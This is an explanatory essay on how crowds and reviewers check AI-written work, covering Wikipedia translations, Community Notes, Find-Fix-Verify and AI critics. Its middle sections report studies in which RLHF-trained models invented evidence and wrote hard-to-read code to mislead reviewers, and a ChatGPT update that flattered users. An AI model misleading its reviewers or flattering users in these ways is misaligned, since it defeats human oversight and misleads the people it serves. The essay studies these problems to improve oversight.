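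A reviewer checking a translated article needs to see the original article as well as the cited sources. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes a project that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the first few translations on a list so as not to pick only bad ones. Some had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences. One draft cited a page of a book for the origins of a French noble family, but that page didn't mention the family. A reviewer would need the book to confirm that error, and the original article to notice any sentence the translator had dropped.

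Editors responded with a rule that applies to translators rather than to individual sentences. A translator from the project who gets four warnings for failed verification within six months is blocked at the next failure, and editors may then delete the translator's other work unless someone takes responsibility for it. The rule relies on the same association effect that exposed Halavais's planted errors.

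In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned the use of AI language models to write or rewrite articles. Its earlier rule had covered only new articles written from scratch (Adair 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still use AI to translate and to suggest improvements to their own writing. Reports about AI text had been overwhelming editors (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The German edition had already adopted a comprehensive ban, with almost two-thirds of voters in favor (heise online, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*).

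The ban saves reviewers' time, because they can remove AI text without checking every claim in it. Wiki Education's staff had probably spent far longer cleaning up the flagged articles than the contributors had spent producing them. But editors now have to decide whether AI wrote a text, and in Wiki Education's experience, tone alone isn't enough to tell. An organisation that wants to use AI output can't adopt such a ban, and still has to find out whether the claims are true.

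### Reviewers who reward confidence

Reviewers who don't open the source judge an answer partly by how sure the writer sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had AI models write answers in more and less assertive styles and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The workers found fewer factual errors in assertive answers than they should have. When people gave an answer a single overall score, they also gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

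Developers also use such scores to train AI systems. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a system more assertive. If it does, each round of training would make the system's errors harder for the same reviewers to notice.

Wen and colleagues (2024) measured that effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train a system on people's approval. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an AI system's answers were correct, before and after the system was trained this way. The training didn't make the system better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems.

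A fall of that size in the catch rate matters even more when a crowd votes. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of the wrong answers before training and 36% afterwards. A majority vote of five reviewers would then catch 68% before training and 25% afterwards.

The trained systems had learned to satisfy the checks that people actually made, using methods nobody had asked for. On the reading questions, they invented or selected evidence to support wrong answers. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read, and some incorrect programs passed all the tests the reviewers thought of. These results are the clearest experimental support for the prediction by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute that training on approval moves errors to where reviewers are weakest. But Wen and colleagues trained small models, and the reviewers were short of time. The size of the effect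 probably depends on how developers collect and use feedback, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to today's leading systems.

A commercial system showed a related problem in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Automatic tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers thought the system's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, then withdrew it within days after users complained in public.

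Users had therefore helped cause the problem and then expose it. A person who rates a single friendly answer may have no reason to object to it. The flattery becomes obvious when people see the system praise one bad idea after another or compare their conversations online. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) likewise found that people rated flattering answers as better and trusted them more, even though such answers made them less willing to repair a quarrel with someone else.

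### When the reviewers use AI too

The crowd workers who supply these judgments may be passing on an AI system's opinion. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* used the workers' keystrokes and a program that recognises AI text to estimate that between 33% and 46% of them had used a language model. A later study by the same group, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste cut that share by about half.

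In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero report that about a third of participants on another platform, Prolific, also admitted using AI to help them answer open-ended survey questions. All these figures concern writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort, and they date from the first years after ChatGPT's release. AI is better and more widely used now. A worker who only clicks "error" or "no error" has less to gain from asking a chatbot, but if they do ask one, the organiser has no text to check for signs of it.

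The AI-assisted summaries were often good, so an organiser who looked at them one by one might be pleased. The trouble is that they resemble each other. Suppose that 30 of 100 workers copy their judgment from the same AI model and the other 70 judge independently. If σ² is the variance of one judgment, the variance of the average is

(70 + 30²) / 100² × σ² = 0.097σ²

which is what about 10 independent reviewers would give. If only 15 workers copy the model, the crowd is worth about 32. Halving the use of AI therefore triples the effective number of reviewers, though 100 people send in answers each time.

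When several reviewers ask the same model, the effect on a particular error depends on whether the model catches it. If five reviewers each have an independent 70% chance of catching an error, a majority catches it 84% of the time. If two of them instead rely on the same model's answer and the model catches the error, the majority catches it 97% of the time. If the model misses it, all three of the other reviewers have to catch it, which happens 34% of the time.

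Organisers have traditionally used test questions with known answers to find workers who aren't paying attention. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of such checks. Test questions can still measure accuracy, since a model that misses planted errors will fail them, but passing them no longer shows that a person did the work.

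The worst case for AI oversight is a worker who asks a chatbot to check an answer that a similar system wrote. Since leading models tend to share errors, the chatbot is likely to approve many of the answers that most need a human check.

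## Which arrangements raise the share of errors caught?

A second chatbot adds little to a review if it makes the same mistakes as the first. For a similar reason, an organiser who already has five readers on each piece may gain more by changing how those readers work than by hiring a sixth. The options in the table address different failures, so the choice depends on which errors the current review misses.

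| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stages for finding, fixing and checking | Reviewers who stop after the easiest error | Several workers per piece, and waiting between stages |
| Panels balanced by political view | Mistakes that one side shares | Recruiting from both sides |
| Publishing only what opposing sides both approve | One-sided voting | Delay, and good corrections that never appear |
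| Planted errors | Inattention, and catch rates nobody knows | Time spent on fake errors |
| Passing doubtful pieces to experts | Pieces too hard for the crowd | Expert time |
| Reading the whole work | Cross-piece errors | Many hours per reader |
| AI critics | Errors that people lack the time or knowledge to find | False alarms and over-reliance |

### Separating finding from judging

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) let writers select text in Microsoft Word and have paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk proofread or shorten it. The workers' effort varied enormously. One worker, asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors, added a single letter. Another, asked to reword a phrase, inserted ten synonyms in a row. As a rule of thumb, about 30% of the results from such open-ended tasks were poor.

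The researchers' remedy, Find-Fix-Verify, has three stages:

1. **Find.** Up to ten workers each mark at least one phrase that needs attention. The software keeps any passage that at least 20% of them marked.
2. **Fix.** Three to five workers see the marked passage within its paragraph, but can rewrite only that passage.
3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers vote on the rewrites. Nobody who wrote one can vote.

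A worker who has to both find and fix an error tends to pick the easiest one. Workers in the second stage can't do this, because the first group has already marked the passage. The low threshold in the first stage also helps. If each of ten workers has a 20% chance of marking an error, at least two of them will mark it 62% of the time, but a majority will less than 1% of the time. A low threshold also produces more false alarms, which the later stages can remove.

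On five short texts containing 49 errors, the crowd found 33 (67%). Word's checker found 15, and the two together found 82%, so only about eight errors were found by both. This way of counting favors the crowd because an error counted as caught if it lay anywhere in a marked passage, even if the workers had marked the passage for a different error. The crowd fixed 29 of the 33, and each of the four it didn't fix shared a passage with at least one other error. Proofreading all five texts, about 520 words in total, cost about $17, and each text took between 42 and 96 minutes.

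The third stage was a weak filter. When workers shortened texts, 37 of their 126 suggestions were ungrammatical. Voters caught 19 of those 37 but also rejected 15 of the 89 grammatical ones, which lowered the ungrammatical share from 29% to 20%. Bernstein and colleagues report no comparison with workers who did all three jobs at once, so it isn't clear how much splitting the jobs contributed.

Splitting the work also created new errors. In one technical text, two workers shortened different parts of a sentence that had two parallel phrases, each with an explanation in brackets. One worker cut the explanation and the other cut the main phrase. Each cut was reasonable by itself, but the halves no longer matched.

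Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue more broadly in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that crowdsourcing workflows constrain complex work. A workflow's designer has to choose the steps before anyone has seen the problem. That is fine for proofreading, where one misspelling rarely changes what the next worker should do. But if a reviewer discovers that the main dataset in a report doesn't exist, the others should stop checking its percentages and find out which conclusions depend on it, and a fixed sequence of tasks has no step for that. The objection also matters for AI systems, since *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers to adapt these designs to chains of language-model calls.

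### Panels balanced by political view

People who judge news stories often disagree because of their politics. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether small panels with equal numbers from each political side could replace professional fact-checkers. Facebook supplied the articles, which its software had selected mainly because they seemed likely to be misleading, had spread widely or concerned politics or health. Three fact-checkers researched 207 of them, spending up to 30 minutes on each. More than 1,100 Americans rated the same articles after reading only the headline and the opening lines.

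The three fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. When laypeople could see who had published the article, the average rating of eight laypeople correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. The difference between 0.58 and 0.62 is small enough to be chance. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66.

This comparison slightly favors the laypeople, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than a single rating and therefore easier to agree with. If the three were about equally reliable, a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to about 0.57 with any one of them, which is slightly lower than the fact-checkers' correlation with each other. That is still impressive for people who spent 36 seconds on each article. A panel of ten laypeople cost about 90 cents per article.

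Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but panels of Democrats alone were not significantly more accurate than mixed panels. A mixed panel is easier to defend to people who think fact-checkers are biased. However, it doesn't correct mistakes that both sides make, and these still limit the effective number of reviewers. Allen and colleagues point out that the two American parties are about the same size. Where one group greatly outnumbers another, averaging could let the majority certify falsehoods about the minority.

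### Publishing only what both sides approve

Community Notes, on the social network X, uses a stricter rule. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful (1, 0.5 or 0). The public sees a note only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the model behind the rule:

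predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a general baseline and iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is. The positions of the rater and the note on a scale learned from past ratings are fᵤ and fₙ. In practice, the scale runs from left to right politically. The remaining term, iₙ, is the helpfulness that neither generosity nor politics explains. A note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must meet a few other conditions.

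If 18 raters at +1 on the scale call a note helpful and two raters at −1 call it unhelpful, its average rating is 0.9. If μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for everyone, these ratings give iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.5, so the note fails. A second note that 80% of raters on each side call helpful has a lower average, 0.8, but it passes because its iₙ is 0.5 and its fₙ is 0.

The example leaves out a penalty for notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that for a note with k ratings, the average rating, after subtracting what the other terms predict, has to reach

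0.40 × (1 + 8.97 / k)

That is 0.76 for a note with ten ratings and 0.47 for one with 50. The penalty protects against a handful of friends voting a note through, but a good note can also fail because too few people rated it.

The Community Notes that X publishes are mostly accurate. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be correct. But X published only 11% of the notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) also found that 30% of the notes that appeared between late 2022 and mid-2024 later disappeared as more ratings came in.

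Notes are also slow. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that, on health topics, the median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and a verdict on the note took another 7.2 hours. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared posts that received a note in 2023 with a weighted mix of similar posts that did not. A note reduced later reposts by 46.1%, but reposts over the post's whole life by only 11.6%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of reposts still to come when the note appeared, which was only about a quarter.

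Other estimates of how well notes work conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one group of researchers first estimated that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61%, but later found no effect on engagement. A note could slow the post it is attached to even if the programme has little effect overall, because few posts get a note and most of those get it late.

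### Raters avoid the hard cases

The low publication rate matters more because notes are missing more often from claims that are hard to check. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, collected 2,250 posts about vaccines for which somebody had proposed a note, and asked 382 people how hard each claim would be to check. Posts rated easiest to check had a 9.3% chance of getting a published note, compared with 5.0% for those rated hardest. People also found the hard claims more believable, so notes were less likely to appear where readers most needed them.

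Volunteers wrote just as many notes on the hard claims, but fewer people rated those notes. The number of "not helpful" ratings didn't rise, which suggests that raters skipped the notes rather than disagreed with them. Only two people judged the difficulty of each post, and they often disagreed, which weakens the evidence. Notes on harder claims also cited fewer sources, so some of them may have deserved less support. But a search-assisted AI model did not find the hard claims more likely to be true, which would have justified leaving them alone.

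When reviewers choose their own pieces, the difficult ones are likely to go unread. Allen and colleagues didn't have this problem because they assigned articles to people and paid them. An organiser who lets reviewers choose can still assign the difficult pieces.

Loosening the rule is another option. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X published earlier. In a test on past data, this would have added 35,945 notes. A randomly chosen set of raters called 86% of these helpful, compared with 91% for the notes X did publish. Under the looser rule, one hostile account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but five accounts working together could push through 17.7% of their targets, up from 4.0%.

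### AI-written notes

Since September 2025, outside developers and X itself have been able to run AI systems that propose notes, though people still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme for X's owner, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the number of notes published per day has risen by 86% since then. One system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes published in June 2026. On 42% of the posts with a published note, no person had proposed one.

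Raters seem to like the AI notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 by people on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 points higher out of 100, and the advantage shrank towards both extremes. Yet X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. On shared posts, two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI notes, and a typical human note had 51 ratings, compared with 22 for a typical AI note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that across X as a whole, by contrast, X published 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human ones.

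Platforms need more raters as the number of notes grows. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of submitted notes grew by a factor of 1.59 from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. AI has made notes easy to write, but the total number of human ratings rose by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 = 1.03).

The Community Writer saves raters' time by predicting their ratings. It skips posts that seem unlikely to get a published note, and it deletes its own notes after as few as three ratings if they look likely to fail. As a result, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes but used only 22% of the ratings. But if raters avoid claims that are hard to check, software that predicts their ratings will learn to avoid those claims too. One of the models that write the notes also learned from what raters had found helpful, and training on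 approval can teach a system to persuade people as well as inform them. Miller and colleagues measure how often raters call the notes helpful, which doesn't show how often the notes are right.

### Planting known errors

None of these figures is a catch rate, because nobody knows how many misleading posts there were. An organiser can measure a catch rate by planting a known number of errors, as the astronomers did with simulated planets and lenses.

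The number of errors to plant depends on what the organiser wants to measure. If a crowd catches 70% of planted errors, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points with 20 planted errors, 9 points with 100 and 4.5 points with 400. Judging each reviewer separately is harder because each one sees few planted errors. If five of the 100 pieces each person reads contain planted errors, a reviewer with a true catch rate of 70% will catch two or fewer 16% of the time, and a reviewer with a catch rate of 40% will catch three or more 32% of the time. A few planted errors can therefore identify people who aren't reading at all, but ranking the others takes many more.

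Planting errors also makes them more common, which should help reviewers stay alert. If 10 pieces in 1,000 contain a real error, adding 100 pieces with planted errors raises the share with errors from 1% to 10% and gives reviewers 10% more to read. Even 10% may be too low, since people in laboratory searches still missed many targets at that prevalence.

Planted errors include only mistakes that somebody thought of, and they are often easier to catch than real ones, as the simulated lenses were. People who plant errors also tend to change a single sentence or number, which tests only for local errors. To test for errors that span several pieces, an organiser would have to, for example, divide one purchase among several contracts or delete every instance of a warning from a manual.

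Planted errors also differ from the real errors in AI output, because some of the errors left in a trained system's work are ones that earlier reviewers approved, whereas planted errors haven't been through review. Organisers can reduce this difference by collecting real errors that reviewers missed and experts later found, and planting those in new work. Someone also has to keep a list of every planted error and remove them all before anyone uses the work.

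### Passing doubtful pieces to experts

Sending experts the items that reviewers disagree on is easy, and it worked well for the Serengeti photographs, but news articles that are hard for the crowd are often hard for experts too. The three fact-checkers in Allen and colleagues' study gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles, and all three gave different verdicts on 9%. Panels of 26 laypeople classified about 83% of articles correctly when the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% when they were not. If an organiser sends a disputed article to one expert, the verdict may depend on which expert it is. Allen and colleagues therefore warn against relying on a single fact-checker.

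Experts could also shorten the delays in Community Notes. Meta, which owns Facebook, has adopted a similar system in the United States. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), the Oversight Board doubts that this system can deal with harmful misinformation, given its delays and how few notes it publishes. The Board reports that a network of European fact-checkers proposed a "fast lane" that might publish professionals' notes automatically or give their votes more weight. But this would give up the requirement that opposing sides agree, which is the system's main defence against the charge of bias.

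Escalation cannot catch an error that every reviewer approves, so experts still need to read some randomly chosen pieces as well.

### Dividing 100 hours between pieces and the whole

Experts who see only the disputed pieces will still miss errors that span more than one piece. Somebody has to read the whole work to catch those, which leaves less time for checking individual pieces.

Suppose an AI-written report has 300 pieces and 40 errors, 30 local and 10 cross-piece. Reading every piece once takes 20 hours in total, and each reader catches half of the local errors and none of the cross-piece ones. One person can read the whole report from start to finish in 10 hours. Because they read faster and look up less, they catch only 10% of the local errors, but they catch 30% of the cross-piece ones. Readers make mistakes independently of each other, and an expert follows up every flag. The last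 column shows the false flags from people who read pieces, assuming each has a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Hours on pieces | Hours on whole reading | Local errors caught (of 30) | Cross-piece errors caught (of 10) | Total | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 29.1 | 0 | 29 | 61 |
| 80 | 20 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 34 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 27.5 | 7.6 | 35 | 39 |
| 40 | 60 | 26.0 | 8.8 | 35 | 26 |
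| 0 | 100 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 29 | 0 |

Having every piece read a fifth time takes 20 hours and turns up about one more error. If two people instead spent those 20 hours between them reading the whole report, they would find about five. In practice the fifth reading would probably turn up even less, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

The best division depends on the mix of errors. If only two of the 40 were cross-piece, the first three rows would all catch 36 or 37, and the choice between them would hardly matter. One serious cross-piece error can still do more damage than many wrong dates, so an organiser might pay for some whole reading. The 30% catch rate is the least certain number in the example. None of the experiments on splitting work has measured it, and it would probably fall for a longer report, as readers tire and forget the early chapters. An experiment could measure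 it by planting cross-piece errors and counting how many readers catch.

### AI critics

A reviewer with limited time can also get help from an AI system that looks for errors and explains them. OpenAI trained an early one, CriticGPT, to criticise computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes a test in which one person inserted a bug into a program, and either a second person or an AI critic then reviewed it. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT instructed to act as a critic both caught many more of the bugs than the people did.

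The human reviewers were contractors who worked on ChatGPT for OpenAI. They spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, but some lacked the specialist knowledge a program required, and the researchers say that better human reviewers exist. CriticGPT had an advantage because its training included inserted bugs like those in the test. Ordinary ChatGPT also did well, which suggests that this training does not fully explain the result. Both models are now far behind the leading systems, so the gap between AI critics and hurried contractors has probably grown.

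Before the Community Writer submits a note, other AI models act as critics and check the draft for usefulness, sources and similarity to past failures. In June 2026, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts from its largest feed and submitted notes for 8,981 of them, so the critics and other filters stopped about 88%. Raters approved notes on only 10.5% of the remaining posts, though some of the other notes failed because they got too few ratings, not because they were wrong. Miller and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected drafts were good, so the critics' false alarm rate is unknown.

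A critic can be useful even when most of its flags are false alarms. Suppose a critic reads 1,000 pieces, 20 of which contain an error, and it catches 80% of the errors but wrongly flags 10% of the sound pieces. It flags 16 real errors and 98 sound pieces. At five minutes each, a person can check all 114 flags in under 10 hours, compared with 83 hours for reading everything. Four errors remain in the 886 pieces the critic didn't flag. A person who catches half of all errors would spend another 74 hours reading those pieces and find about two of the four.

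People may stop looking for those four. In the experiment with Gemini's suggested answers, overall accuracy rose, but accuracy fell on the questions Gemini got wrong.

To guard against relying too much on the critic, reviewers can record their own verdict before they see the critic's, but they then have to read every piece in full. It takes less work to withhold the critic on a random tenth of the pieces and have experts check a sample of both groups. If reviewers with the critic miss kinds of errors that reviewers without it catch, they are relying on it too much.
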